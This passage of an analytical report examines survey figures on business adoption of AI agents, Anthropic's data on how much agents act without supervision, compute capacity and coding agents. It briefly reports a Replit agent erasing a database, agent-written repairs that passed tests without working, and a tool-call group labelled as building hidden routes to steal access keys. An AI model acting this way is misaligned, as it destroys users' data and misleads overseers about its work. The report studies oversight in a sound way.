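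KPMG's *AI at Scale* (2026) acknowledges the fall but says it did not match what the firm saw among its leading clients. KPMG attributes the fall to executives adopting a stricter definition of a true agent. The series offers some support for this. As the deployed share fell, the share running pilots rose from 55% to 62%, as would happen if some executives reclassified modest systems as pilots.

A change in who answered probably mattered too. The fourth-quarter sample had 130 people. Even a perfectly random sample of that size can miss the true figure by seven or eight points in either direction, and a panel of executives who agree to take a survey isn't random. Other answers also swung sharply in that wave, and some of them later swung back:

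- In the third quarter of 2025, 76% of respondents expected people mainly to manage and direct agents over the next few years. In the fourth quarter KPMG recorded 27%, and in the first quarter of 2026 the figure was 57%.
- No respondents reported that employees were resisting agents in the third quarter. In the fourth, KPMG found that 46% reported slight resistance. By early 2026 resistance of any kind was down to 5%.
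- The share who agreed that new AI-based competitors were already taking market share went from 14% to 76% in three months.

Large companies are unlikely to have changed that much in a single quarter. The reported share probably fell because the fourth-quarter respondents were a different mix of people or understood the questions differently. KPMG's published tables for that wave add to the doubt, because they show 305 responses while the text describes 130 leaders.

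The doubling that followed, from 26% to 54%, is just as doubtful. In the first quarter of 2026, KPMG ran the survey as part of its global survey for the first time, with 237 American respondents and new categories. The 54% combines companies that were scaling or deploying agents (40%), orchestrating several (9%) and developing systems of several agents (6%), which add up to 55% because of rounding. Companies in the last category may not have deployed anything. Leaving them out gives 49%, which is still far above 26%, so the new categories can't explain the whole increase. A change of respondents could explain much of the rest.

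KPMG's *Investment and AI Agent Deployment Surge as Execution Becomes the Differentiator* (2026) omits the fall and gives the trend as 12% in 2024, then 33%, then 54%. It also dates the 33% to the second quarter of 2024, a year before the date in KPMG's earlier report. The summary therefore suggests a steady climb over two years, although the survey recorded a steep rise, a fall and another steep rise in about one year.

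The share of organisations running agents changed little in the spring of 2026. KPMG surveyed 204 executives between 28 April and 25 May, and 53% said their organisations ran agents. The share orchestrating several agents, however, had doubled to 18%.

KPMG surveys industries separately, with 100 executives in each, and results from these smaller samples fluctuate even more. In early 2026, 80% of technology companies, 47% of banks, and 39% of asset managers and private equity firms reported deploying agents. One quarter later, KPMG's *AI Investment and Agent Deployment Hold Steady Amid Growing Focus on Pragmatism* (2026) put the last group at 19%. It is unlikely that half of the firms with agents withdrew them within three months.

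### The autumn 2026 figure

The most recent wave, from the third quarter of 2026, gives the 62% now quoted in headlines. KPMG describes this figure on the same web page both as the share of executives "reporting deployment" and as the share of organisations "building, testing, or deploying" agents. The second description would normally include pilots. But if pilots counted, the comparable figure for the previous quarter would be 88% (53% who had deployed agents plus 35% who were piloting them), and 62% would be a steep fall, whereas KPMG reports a rise. The broader wording is therefore probably a mistake, and the 62% is probably the sum of the same three categories as before.

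If so, all of the growth from 53% in the second quarter to 62% in the third came from companies developing or implementing multi-agent systems, in which several agents work together on a job. Their share rose from 6% to 25%, while the share in the other categories fell from 47% to 37%. Some companies may have moved from simpler agents to more elaborate ones and still have agents in use. Others may only have started building. KPMG's category does not separate the two, so the rise in the total is weak evidence that more companies had agents at work. Nine points is also about the largest difference that chance would usually produce between two samples of around 200.

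These qualifications disappeared as the figure spread. *AI Agents Enterprise Adoption Hits 62%, KPMG Survey* (Blake, 2026) describes the 62% as companies "deploying or developing" agents, but its headline presents them all as deploying. The article also gives the earlier 6% for multi-agent systems as the figure for the whole of 2025, although KPMG recorded it in the first two quarters of 2026.

### McKinsey's comparison of large and small firms

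McKinsey's next survey gives a steadier measure of change because McKinsey asked a much larger sample the same question a year apart. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1,719 responses collected between 4 May and 8 June 2026. It defined agents as systems that can autonomously plan and carry out several steps of a workflow and are built on foundation models, the general-purpose models behind products such as ChatGPT. Respondents came from 97 countries, and 36% worked for organisations with revenue above $1 billion, according to IDM's *Agent Use Follows Industry Value, Not Hype*.

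The share of organisations scaling agents in one or more functions rose from 27% to 40% in a year among those with revenue of at least $1 billion, but stayed at about 22% among smaller ones. Weighted by the number of organisations in each group, the share for the whole sample was roughly 29%, up from 23% the year before. Almost all of the growth was among large companies, so a survey of only those companies will greatly overstate how fast agents are spreading in business generally.

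Many more organisations had tried agents than were scaling them. Among large organisations, 73% had at least begun to experiment, compared with 59% of smaller ones. IT had the highest figure for a single function, at 12%, followed by knowledge management at 11% and software engineering at 10%. Manufacturing had the lowest, at 3%. Respondents at technology companies were the most likely to report using agents, especially in software engineering.

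McKinsey's results for large companies can be compared with KPMG's because both firms use a $1 billion threshold. For spring 2026, Tinkoff and colleagues found 40% in McKinsey's survey, while KPMG found 53%, or 47% without the companies that were only developing multi-agent systems. Some of the remaining gap could come from who answered, since KPMG asks senior leaders in the United States and McKinsey asks employees at every level worldwide. An executive may count an agent that the company has announced but staff have barely seen, and a junior employee may not know about an agent in another department. McKinsey's results for individual companies are therefore no more certain than KPMG's, but its larger sample and consistent question make it a better guide to the trend.

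Deloitte predicted that 25% of companies using generative AI would launch agent pilots or proofs of concept in 2025. McKinsey's and KPMG's survey results for that year both suggest that the actual share was well above that, at least among the kinds of organisation that answer such surveys.

### Official statistics

National statistical offices sample from registers of all businesses, so their results include the restaurants, builders and shops that consultancies rarely survey. The offices also have no commercial interest in promoting agents. But their main surveys cover AI in general, not agents specifically.

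The US Census Bureau's Business Trends and Outlook Survey asks a very large sample of employers whether their business used AI in the previous two weeks. For most of its history, the question covered AI used "in producing goods or services" and gave examples that included "virtual agents". In a questionnaire first written in 2023, that phrase would have meant chatbots more than systems that act, so its inclusion does not make the survey a measure of agent use. In late 2025 the Bureau widened the question to AI used in any business function. The reported rate then rose from about one firm in ten to about one in six, mostly because firms that used AI for tasks such as marketing or bookkeeping could now answer yes.

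Eurostat, the European Union's statistical office, runs an annual survey of enterprises with at least ten employees. In 2025, 20% of them used at least one AI technology on its list. The category closest to agents is software that automates workflows or assists with decisions, which also includes systems that follow fixed rules with some machine learning added. About 17% of enterprises with 10 to 49 employees used AI, compared with 55% of those with 250 or more. The overall figure is close to that for small enterprises because there are so many of them.

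These statistics still set an upper limit on the share of businesses that run agents. Every agent is an AI system, so if about a fifth of businesses use any AI, fewer than a fifth should run agents. The limit is approximate because some businesses will have agents inside software that they don't think of as AI, but KPMG's 62% and even Google Cloud's 52% are too far above it to apply to businesses in general.

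### Which figures can be compared

The table groups the figures by what each researcher counted. Figures in the same row are the most comparable, provided their dates and company sizes also match.

| What counts | Companies with revenue of $1 billion or more | Other samples |
|---|---|---|
| Scaling in one particular function | – | At most 10% in 2025 (McKinsey) and 12% in 2026 (Tinkoff and colleagues) |
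| Deployed or in production | 42%, then 26%, in late 2025 (KPMG) | 11% in 2025 (Deloitte); 17% in mid-2025 (Enterprise DNA, on Gartner); 19% (Databricks); 52% of generative AI users in 2025 (Google Cloud) |
| Scaling in at least one function | 27% in 2025, 40% in 2026 (Tinkoff and colleagues) | 22% of smaller organisations in 2026 (Tinkoff and colleagues) |
| Deployed, or developing a multi-agent system | 54%, 53% and 62% in 2026 (KPMG) | – |
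| Piloting or further along | 97% in Q3 2025 (KPMG) | 75% of organisations with 250 or more staff in mid-2025 (Gartner) |
| At least one active agent | 80% of the Fortune 500 in late 2025 (Microsoft) | – |

Deloitte, Gartner and Databricks report roughly similar figures for 2025, with between a tenth and a fifth of organisations using agents regularly. McKinsey's figure for that year is slightly higher, at 23%. Google Cloud's 52% looks like an exception. Its survey covered senior leaders at companies that had already committed to generative AI, but this choice of companies explains only part of the difference. These leaders may also have been quicker to call a tool an agent.

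Microsoft, Google Cloud and Databricks all sell agents, but the first two published high figures and Databricks published a low one, so a publisher's commercial interest doesn't reliably predict its figure. Either kind of figure can be useful to a consultancy, because a high one suggests to clients that competitors are ahead and a low one suggests that agents are difficult to introduce without help. Sponsors seem to influence which stage researchers choose for the headline more than they influence the answers, as Deloitte's 11% and possible 63% illustrate.

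### The likely range in late 2026

Among companies with revenue of at least $1 billion, probably between 35% and 50% had agents in regular use by late 2026. The best single estimate is McKinsey's 40% from May and June. KPMG's figures, excluding multi-agent systems, were 47% in the second quarter and 37% in the third. The true share could be somewhat higher if the share among McKinsey's large companies has kept rising by about a percentage point a month, or if many of the multi-agent systems in KPMG's autumn survey are already in regular use.

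The share running agents is more likely to be 20% to 25% among the kind of smaller organisations that answer consultancies' surveys, since McKinsey found almost no growth among them in a year.

No survey directly measures the share of all businesses that are scaling agents, but a rough estimate is 5%. In McKinsey's 2026 sample, 89% of organisations used AI regularly and 22% of the smaller ones were scaling agents, which is about one in four AI users. Official statistics show that about a fifth of all businesses use AI, so if the same ratio holds for them, about 5% of all businesses are scaling agents. The true share could be lower because official surveys count even light use of AI, or higher because use has grown since those surveys and agents are now built into ordinary software. A figure above 10% would be hard to reconcile with the official data.

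## How much agents do without a person

Adoption surveys rarely show how closely people supervise their agents. Model providers have better evidence because their systems record what each agent did and when a person stepped in. The fullest public analysis of such records is Anthropic's February 2026 study, which covers late 2025 and the first weeks of 2026.

### Two sets of records

Part of the data comes from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Because Anthropic built the product, it can follow a whole session and see whether the user approved each action, let them all run without approval, or interrupted the agent. Nearly all Claude Code use is programming.

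The rest comes from Anthropic's public API, which other companies' software uses to send requests to Claude. It covers thousands of customers and many kinds of work, including customer service, sales and finance. Here Anthropic sees only separate tool calls, each with its accompanying instructions and conversation, so the evidence on how long an agent works alone comes from Claude Code. The API provides the evidence on what agents do outside programming.

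### How long Claude Code works between instructions

A turn in Claude Code ends when Claude finishes, asks a question or is interrupted. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds and stayed between 40 and 55 seconds for months. Almost every percentile below the 99th was similarly stable. The 99.9th percentile, the length that only one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes around the start of October 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026.

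The Decoder, a technology news site, described this as a near doubling of the "longest autonomous work sessions". But the measure covers turns, and a session typically contains about four, so a turn this long would occur in roughly one session in 250.

Anthropic noted that the figure rose gradually, without jumping when new models came out. It inferred that better models could not be the only cause, and suggested that users were also coming to trust the tool and giving it more ambitious tasks. The inference is reasonable but not conclusive, because users may need weeks to find out what a new model can do, so better models alone could also produce a gradual rise.

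The figure then fell somewhat after mid-January. Claude Code's user base doubled between January and mid-February, and Anthropic thought the newcomers might use it differently. It also suspected that people had returned from holiday hobby projects to more tightly defined work. The newcomers could also explain why the median hardly moved, because their short turns may have offset longer ones from established users.

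Between August and December 2025, the average number of times Anthropic's staff intervened per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3, while Claude's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. Anthropic concluded that models could already handle more autonomy than people gave them.

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (June 2026) counted actions instead of minutes, so a faster model does not lower the result. Each prompt led to about ten actions on average and sometimes more than 100. People whom Anthropic's classifier rated as novices at their task got about five actions per prompt, while those it rated as experts got about twelve.

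Both studies covered only interactive sessions, in which somebody is there to type. Anthropic acknowledges that the non-interactive use it left out of the June study is "a substantial share of activity". A script that starts Claude Code every night to check a company's software would count as non-interactive. Because people are least involved in such runs, the published figures probably understate how much Claude Code does alone.

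### Automatic approval and interruptions

By default, Claude Code asks permission before each action, but users can let it proceed without asking. In Anthropic's February data, people with fewer than 50 sessions used full automatic approval in roughly 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. More experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9% of turns, versus 5% for people with around ten sessions.

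The rates of automatic approval and interruption can rise together because someone who reviews each step before approving it has little reason to interrupt. Suppose Claude is about to delete a folder of old test files that a colleague still needs. A new user sees the request and refuses it. An experienced user who has turned on automatic approval notices what the agent is about to do and stops it. Both users have supervised the agent, but refusing a request doesn't count as an interruption.

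The interruption rate is still low. If interruptions fell at random across four-turn sessions, about 19% of beginners' sessions and 31% of experienced users' sessions would contain at least one. Anthropic considers the higher rate a sign of active monitoring, although it notes that experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more correction. The records don't indicate how closely experienced users watched the other 91% of their turns, because a turn without an interruption looks the same whether or not the user was watching.

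The rise in automatic approval may also partly reflect who keeps using the tool. The data include only people who signed up after September 19, 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions by the time the study appeared had averaged about five a day. People who used the tool that heavily may have been more willing to trust an agent from the start. Others may have changed the default setting because they disliked it.

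Claude also limits its own running time by stopping to ask questions, so a short turn can come from an agent that asks a lot as well as from a user who wants close control. Claude stopped to ask more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, and on complex tasks it stopped itself more often than people interrupted it. It most often stopped to offer a choice between approaches (35% of stops), while 11% of stops were to get approval or confirmation before acting. People most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or a correction (32% of interruptions), and in 17% of cases they interrupted because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. Anthropic cautions that Claude may ask needless questions or fail to stop when it should.

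### A million tool calls

For the API, Anthropic drew a random sample of 998,481 tool calls and had Claude label each one from its context.

| Claude's label | Share of calls | Main reason for caution |
|---|---|---|
| At least one safeguard, such as limited permissions or required approval | 80% | An agent with limited permissions counts even if nobody is watching it |
| A person apparently involved in some way | 73% | Claude sometimes saw involvement where there was none |
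| Irreversible | 0.8% | One such action may complete a job of many calls |
| Software engineering | Nearly 50% | Coding takes many small calls |

The 73% is the share of calls in which Claude judged that a person was involved "in some way", a much looser condition than a person approving the action. When Anthropic checked labels by hand, Claude was nearly always right that a call had no person involved, but it sometimes identified a person wrongly. For example, an agent that moderates comments handles text written by people who are not supervising it. Anthropic therefore treats its estimates of human involvement as upper bounds. That would leave at least 27% of calls without a person, unless a customer's staff checked the action at a later stage that Anthropic could not see.

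People were less involved in harder work. Claude found some human involvement in 87% of calls on the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, compared with 67% of calls on highly complex ones, such as writing a compiler. Approving each step becomes tedious as a task grows from five steps to 500. Anthropic also suspects that complex tasks come disproportionately from experienced users, who give agents more freedom.

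Claude judged 0.8% of the calls in the sample to be irreversible, or about 8,000, including actions such as sending an email to a customer. Even if no person was involved in any of them, less than 1% of calls would be both irreversible and unattended. The share of jobs that include such a call could be far higher. For example, an agent might make 99 calls to look up a customer's history, check the rules and draft a reply, then one more to send it. That job includes an irreversible action even though only 1% of its calls are irreversible.

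Claude also scored each call from 1 to 10 for risk and for autonomy, and Anthropic averaged the scores over groups of similar actions. Routine checks on whether computer systems were running scored 8.0 for autonomy and 1.1 for risk. Sending meeting reminders scored 7.6 for autonomy and 1.7 for risk, while retrieving patients' medical records scored 3.2 for autonomy and 4.4 for risk. In general, agents acted most autonomously where a mistake would do little harm. A few groups scored high on both measures, including one for building hidden routes to steal access keys, but Anthropic believes many of the most alarming cases were security tests. The averages could hide dangerous individual calls, and Anthropic excluded any group with too few customers or calls, so a rare but serious use would not appear.

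These results describe one provider's customers, and agents built on other companies' models may be supervised differently. For privacy reasons, Anthropic's researchers couldn't read the underlying data to check Claude's labels, though they validated some against internal data. Counting calls inflates software engineering's share, and no other field accounted for more than a few percent. The overall figures for safeguards and human involvement therefore depend heavily on how programmers work, and could be very different at a hospital or bank.

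### How much is left to Claude's judgement

In June 2026 Anthropic's Economic Index, a recurring study of what people use Claude for, rated how much Claude decided in each conversation, from 1 ("none") to 5 ("extreme"). Calculations and translations scored lowest, because the sum or the original text largely determines the answer. Apps, websites, games and presentations scored highest.

This scale measures how much an agent decides for itself, regardless of how closely a person supervises it. An agent that translated a thousand contracts overnight with nobody watching would score low, while one that designed a website would score high even if a person approved every file.

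Claude Code sessions scored 0.37 points higher on average than conversations in the chat product and Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office tasks. They scored higher for 26 of the 31 kinds of output compared. About two-thirds of the difference arose because people left more to Claude when producing the same kind of output, and the rest came from differences in what they produced.

Blog posts and articles are the clearest example. The requests were similar, but the median conversation in chat or Cowork took 13 rounds, while the median Claude Code session had one human prompt. The records end with the session, so the person may have rewritten the post afterwards.

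Opus, Anthropic's most capable class of models, runs 54% of Claude Code sessions, compared with 10% of those in chat and Cowork. But among conversations that used the less powerful Sonnet, Claude Code still scored 0.26 points higher. Anthropic concluded that the product probably matters more than the model. The gap may instead come from differences between users. Someone who writes a blog post in a coding tool is likely to be a programmer used to giving full instructions at the start, and comparing conversations on the same model does not remove that difference.

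The 0.37-point gap is less than a tenth of the scale's range. It might have been wider if Anthropic had compared Claude Code with chat alone, because Cowork is also an agent.

When Claude does more work, the person may do more too. Anthropic compared work-related chat and Cowork conversations about tasks typical of the best-paid third of occupations with those about tasks typical of the worst-paid third. On tasks from the best-paid occupations, Claude produced 1.34 times as much per turn and users took 1.53 times as many turns.

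### Agents waiting for people

Anthropic's most recent evidence, *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, October 2026), reported that by August interactive agents at the company were working six hours for every hour that employees worked. This ratio counts only agents that staff were directing, not fully autonomous ones, according to *Anthropic发布内部就业报告* from the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻. The combined hours of both kinds had overtaken human hours in March.

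A ratio of six to one can arise without any agent working alone for long, if an employee keeps six agents busy and answers each of them every few minutes. The study's other results suggest that people often can't answer that quickly. *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), published in Fortune, reports that agents spent 80% of the elapsed time in Claude sessions waiting for a person.

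Staff also cannot read everything the agents write. In *Anthropic and the changing nature of work* (2026), the software engineer Lorin Hochstein sets out the study's estimates of how long it would take to read a week of agents' output at 250 words a minute: 12 hours for marketing and communications, 26 for legal and policy staff, and 424 for engineering and research. An engineer who did nothing else for a 40-hour week would get through less than a tenth of it. To stay in the loop, these engineers have to read selected parts, rely on tests or have one agent check another.

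Anthropic's employees have started building tools for this purpose, including an agent that sorts other agents' requests. Quiroz-Gutierrez reported that the share of interactive sessions devoted to managing agents rose from 10% to 22%. One engineer complained that agents report trivial and serious problems with the same urgency. Hochstein also observed that the study does not discuss whether keeping agents busy matters to the business. An idle agent costs much less than an idle employee, so the 80% is better evidence of a shortage of human attention than of waste.

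The closest comparison is OpenAI's research staff, whose agents also ran for longer than the staff worked but often needed help with longer tasks. In *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*, an analysis for the research group Epoch AI, Emberson reports that the value of those researchers' coding-agent use, at the prices outside developers pay, has recently been doubling about every month. That growth could come from researchers leaving agents alone for longer or from starting more of them. Both companies make the agents, and their staff know them better than almost anyone, so most firms probably run far fewer agent hours per employee.

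### Capacity to run agents

The number of agents that can run at once also depends on the supply of chips. In November 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the world's capacity to run agents had grown 4.6-fold in the year to mid-2026. Raw computing capacity grew 2.6-fold (Li, *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*).

The two figures differ because running an agent takes more than fast arithmetic. To produce each piece of text, a chip must fetch the model's parameters and the stored record of earlier steps from memory, and an agent that has worked for an hour may have a very long record. Large models are also spread over many chips that must exchange data. The estimate uses an index, introduced in *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (Li, 2026), that accounts for memory and communication between chips. A newer chip that improves on both can therefore support many more agents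 without a matching gain in arithmetic speed.

However, this is an estimate of capacity rather than use. It starts from chip sales, and some of the chips sold may not be running yet because they need space and power in a data centre. Chips in operation also do other work. AI developers divide theirs between research, training new models and serving customers, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). Outside the leading laboratories, Epoch AI lists likely uses that include image generation, biology, robotics and recommender systems, which choose the posts and products people see online.

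Agents seem to be using a growing share of the computing capacity that serves customers. Quilici, Shan and Ibarra (2026) wrote in *AgentX* in August that long agent tasks now dominate the traffic of models in regular use, and that businesses' spending on OpenAI's agents overtook their spending on ChatGPT in April. Traffic here means computing work, so one coding agent that rereads a large body of software at every step can account for more of it than a great many people asking short questions.

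In *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, Li and Bye (2026) calculated from projected memory chip shipments for 2025 through 2027 that the new hardware, running today's best models, could supply as many hours as 140 million to 700 million full-time employees. This is a forecast of capacity, not of how many agents will be put to work. They assumed that agents run day and night, or 168 hours a week compared with about 40 for a full-time employee, so roughly 33 million to 170 million agents would be running at once. With a cheaper model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, the number would be about 1.9 billion.

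It is uncertain whether there will be enough work for them. Li and Bye estimate that if a fifth of that hardware served paying customers at current prices, it would bring in $2.6 trillion to $5.3 trillion a year. The leading developers' revenue would reach only about $1 trillion by the end of 2027, even if it kept growing fivefold annually. In May, however, Sevilla (2026) found in *Is a compute crunch coming?* that demand for tokens appeared to be growing much faster than supply. Both findings could be right, because a shortage in 2026 could turn into a glut if demand slows or prices fall.

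More chips would not relieve the shortage of human attention that Wilmers and colleagues found at Anthropic. An agent waiting for an answer produces no text and needs little computing power. If agents keep stopping for answers as often as they do now, people would have to give several times as many answers for agents to use several times the computing capacity.

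## Coding agents

Software engineering accounted for nearly half of the tool calls in Anthropic's API sample, far more than any other field. Forecasts for the field were also unusually specific, and most of their deadlines have passed.

### What Amodei and Zuckerberg forecast

On 10 March 2025 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said at the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, that AI would be writing 90% of code in three to six months, and might be writing essentially all of it in twelve. He said programmers would still have to specify what an application should do, decide its overall design, make it work with other people's code and judge whether it was secure. He expected AI to take over those tasks eventually, but gave no date.

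Two months earlier, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, had forecast that "probably in 2025" Meta and its competitors would have an AI that could "effectively be a sort of mid-level engineer", though it would be very expensive to run at first (Fortune, 2025). In an April interview, Dwarkesh Podcast's *Mark Zuckerberg*, he forecast that AI would write most of Meta's code within 18 months. He said he didn't mean autocomplete but a system that takes a goal, runs tests, finds problems and writes better code than a very good member of the team. Engadget's *Mark Zuckerberg 'predicts' AI will write most of Meta's code* criticised him for changing his forecast. The new forecast did have a later date, but it was also about how much of Meta's code AI would write rather than how skilled an engineer it would be.

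Amodei went further at the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2026, saying that AI might be six to twelve months from handling most or all of software engineering (Fortune, 2026).

| Forecast | Deadline | What it is about |
|---|---|---|
| Zuckerberg, January 2025: an AI that can be a mid-level engineer | "Probably" the end of 2025 | Capability |
| Amodei, March 2025: AI writes 90% of code | June to September 2025 | Share of code |
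| Amodei, March 2025: AI "may" write essentially all code | March 2026 | Share of code |
| Zuckerberg, April 2025: AI writes most of Meta's code | April to October 2026 | Share of code |
| Amodei, January 2026: AI does most or all of software engineering | July 2026 to January 2027 | Share of work |

### Share of code, share of changes and share of work

AI can write a high share of a team's code without replacing any human work. Suppose a team writes 1,000 lines of code a week by hand. It then starts using an agent, which adds 9,000 lines a week of tests, scripts and internal dashboards that nobody would otherwise have written. AI now writes 90% of the team's code, but the programmers write as much as before.

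Counting changes can give a very different result from counting lines. If an agent's 9,000 lines arrive in one pull request (a proposed change that someone reviews before it joins the main code) and the programmers' 1,000 lines arrive in nine, the agent has written 90% of the code and made 10% of the changes. The agent's acceptance rate is a separate measure, the share of its own proposals that people merge. An agent with a high acceptance rate may still contribute very little if it makes few proposals.

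The share of engineering work that agents do is harder to measure, because engineers also talk to users, choose designs, review colleagues' code and deal with failures. If writing code takes a quarter of an engineer's week and an agent instantly does 90% of the writing, the engineer saves 22.5% of the week and could then do about 30% more work. That is far less than the tenfold gain one might infer from "90% of the code". The actual gain could be smaller, because somebody has to check the agent's code, or larger if the agent also helps with design and debugging.

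As of May 2026, Claude had written more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged, up from a low single-digit percentage before Claude Code's release in February 2025, according to the company's *When AI builds itself*. A viral post misreported this as 80% of Anthropic's engineers having "moved to agents". State of AI's *No, 80% of Anthropic's Engineers Haven't Moved to Agents* (2026) traced the error and explained that the original figure referred to the share of code.

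In the second quarter of 2026, a typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. The company called this "almost certainly an overstatement" of the gain in productivity. When it polled 130 of its research staff, their median estimate was that they produced about four times as much with its Mythos Preview model as they would without AI, but they were judging their own output. In its November account of AI-assisted research, OpenAI also counts lines of code changed, experiments run and the capability of the resulting models as separate outputs.

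### From a reported fault to a merged change

In this example, a clinic's booking software shows appointments an hour late after the clocks change. A patient complains, and a receptionist reports the fault to the company that makes the software. The table shows how a coding agent repairs the fault.

| Step | What the agent does | Where a person enters |
|---|---|---|
| Setup | Loads the project's instructions and permissions | A developer has written the instructions and chosen which commands the agent may run |
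| Issue | Reads the report and finds the code that converts times | The developer decides the fault is worth fixing and assigns it |
| Plan | Proposes to correct the conversion and rewrite all stored appointments | The developer accepts the correction but refuses the rewrite as too risky |
| Edit and test | Writes a test that reproduces the fault, then changes the code until the test passes | The developer can watch and interrupt, or do something else |
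| Pull request | Submits the change with a summary | A colleague reviews it and asks about clinics in other time zones |
| Revision | Adds that case and runs the tests again | The colleague approves the result |
| Merge | Nothing, unless the project allows automatic merging | The developer merges the change and releases it to clinics |

The agent may write every line of this repair, and a repository would then record the code as entirely AI-written. But people decided what to fix, ruled out a dangerous step and noticed a missing case. A company could automate more of the process, for example by having another agent review the change and merging it automatically once the tests pass.

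Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 experienced developers about how they supervise agents. They found four kinds of oversight, which correspond to steps in the table: setting limits beforehand, planning with the agent, monitoring it as it runs, and reviewing the result. Earlier research had mostly covered monitoring and review, so it missed the oversight that happens before an agent starts. Usage records that count only interruptions can miss it too, because a developer who spends twenty minutes writing good instructions may never interrupt the agent and will look uninvolved.

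Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed 17 developers about coding agents. Developers said that agents' code was hard to review, and some treated passing tests as a guarantee that it was correct. The researchers concluded that developers aim for efficient rather than perfect oversight. Twelve of the 17 worked at Microsoft, as did the interviewers, and nearly all used agents several times a week. Less experienced developers probably find review even harder.

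### Why code suits agents

An agent needs to know whether its last step worked, and a coding agent can often find out within seconds. A program that contains an error may fail to run. If it runs, automated tests can compare its results with the expected ones, and the agent can use a failed test to choose its next change. An agent that writes a marketing plan gets no comparable signal, and the first real evidence may come months later in the sales figures.

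Programmers can also undo most changes to code because they keep every earlier version, and an agent can work on a separate copy that affects nobody until someone merges it. This makes it reasonable to let the agent try something and throw the attempt away. Coding also suits agents because code, error messages and documentation are all text that a language model can read directly.

In April 2026, an engineer at Anthropic assigned Claude a stubborn class of errors in the company's API. State of AI reports that Claude, working alone, released over 800 fixes, after which the errors occurred a thousandth as often. The supervising engineer estimated that the work would have taken a person four years. Although the job was large, it had a clear measure of success that Claude could check after every fix.

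Tests are a weaker safeguard than they seem, because they check only the cases somebody thought to include. In the booking example, the agent's first version passed its tests but would have shown the wrong time at clinics in other time zones. When the agent writes both the code and the tests, the same misunderstanding can affect both. Dhanorkar and colleagues cite studies of agent-written repairs that passed their tests but didn't work.

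Restoring earlier code doesn't undo what the newer code did while it ran. Dhanorkar and colleagues list irreversible errors that include deleted files and a case in which an agent from Replit, a programming tools company, erased a database. Agents are therefore riskier when they operate live systems than when they edit code and run it on test data.

### Traces of agents in public repositories

Researchers can look for agents in public code without asking anyone, because many agents leave traces. Some name themselves as co-author of a change. Projects may also contain a configuration file with instructions for a particular agent.

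A study of 128,000 public projects on GitHub, the largest code-hosting site, used two kinds of mark to detect coding agents. It estimated that 16% to 23% of the projects had used agents by the end of October 2025, according to Anthropic's June 2026 report on Claude Code. A follow-up with the same method found rates more than twice as high among projects created after that date, which implies that agents were active in at least a third of them.

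Anthropic summarised this as a doubling in the share of GitHub projects with agent activity, but the follow-up it cites covered only newly created projects. Older projects, such as a program finished in 2019, may receive few changes of any kind, so the share of all projects with agent activity has probably grown by less than the share among new ones.

*The Rise of AI Teammates in Software Engineering (SE) 3.0* (2025), by Hao Li, Haoxiang Zhang and Ahmed Hassan, introduced AIDev, a dataset of more than 456,000 pull requests that five agents (OpenAI Codex, Devin, GitHub Copilot, Cursor and Claude Code) made to about 61,000 repositories. The agents often worked faster than people, but maintainers accepted their pull requests less often, and the changes were structurally simpler. One developer used an agent to submit as many pull requests in three days as in the previous three years. A few such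 heavy users can account for many of the pull requests in a dataset.

*On the Use of Agentic Coding* (Watanabe et al., 2025) found a fairly small gap in acceptance between pull requests that developers made with Claude Code and those written by people. Maintainers merged about 84% of 567 Claude Code pull requests across 157 projects, compared with about 91% of the human ones. Roughly 55% of the merged Claude Code pull requests needed no further changes.

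These rates probably overstate how often agents succeed, because a developer who gets a useless result usually discards it before it becomes a pull request. Both datasets are from 2025 and mostly predate the improvement that led Andrej Karpathy to say coding agents had basically worked only since that December. Current models would do better on the same tasks, but acceptance rates may not have risen as much if developers now give agents harder tasks.

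Detection misses a good deal of agent use. Developers can switch off the co-author line or commit an agent's code under their own names, and most companies keep their code in private repositories that researchers can't search. Detection can also count projects that no longer use an agent, because a configuration file may remain long after people have stopped using it. On balance, the counts probably underestimate how many projects use agents. They are a poor guide to how much code agents write, since a project with one agent-assisted change counts the same as one an agent built from scratch.

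### Who plans and who executes

Usage records show how users and coding agents divide the work, which repositories do not show. For its June report, Anthropic had Claude read transcripts of about 400,000 interactive Claude Code sessions and list the meaningful decisions in each. Claude classed a decision as planning if it concerned what to do, which approach to take or what counted as finished, and as execution if it concerned which files to change, what code to write or which commands to run. It then attributed each decision to the user or the agent.

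On average, people made about 70% of the planning decisions and 20% of the execution decisions. Claude worked longer between instructions when it controlled more of the planning. It took about 16 actions per prompt in sessions where it made over 80% of the planning decisions, compared with about eight where users kept control of execution. In about 2% of sessions, it averaged more than 100 actions per prompt.

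The percentages give every decision equal weight, although choosing what a hospital's booking system should do matters more than naming a file. A person may determine most of the result with a single planning decision. An execution decision can also have large consequences if it introduces a security flaw that nobody notices.

The work people did with Claude Code also changed. Between October 2025 and April 2026, the share of sessions spent fixing broken code fell from 33% to 19%. The share spent operating software, such as deploying it or monitoring a running system, rose from 14% to 21%, and the combined share for writing and data analysis roughly doubled to 20%. Anthropic's estimate of what the average task would cost on a freelance marketplace rose by 27% over the same period.

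To study what users contribute, Anthropic rated their expertise in the task at hand. An accountant who has never used Python counts as an expert if she can tell Claude exactly which rules a script must enforce and notice when the script handles a case wrongly. Novices' sessions reached "verified success" 15% of the time, compared with 28% to 33% for users rated intermediate or higher. Verified success requires hard evidence, such as passing tests or the user's explicit confirmation. Sessions were at least partly successful 77% of the time for novices and more than 90% of the time for the others.

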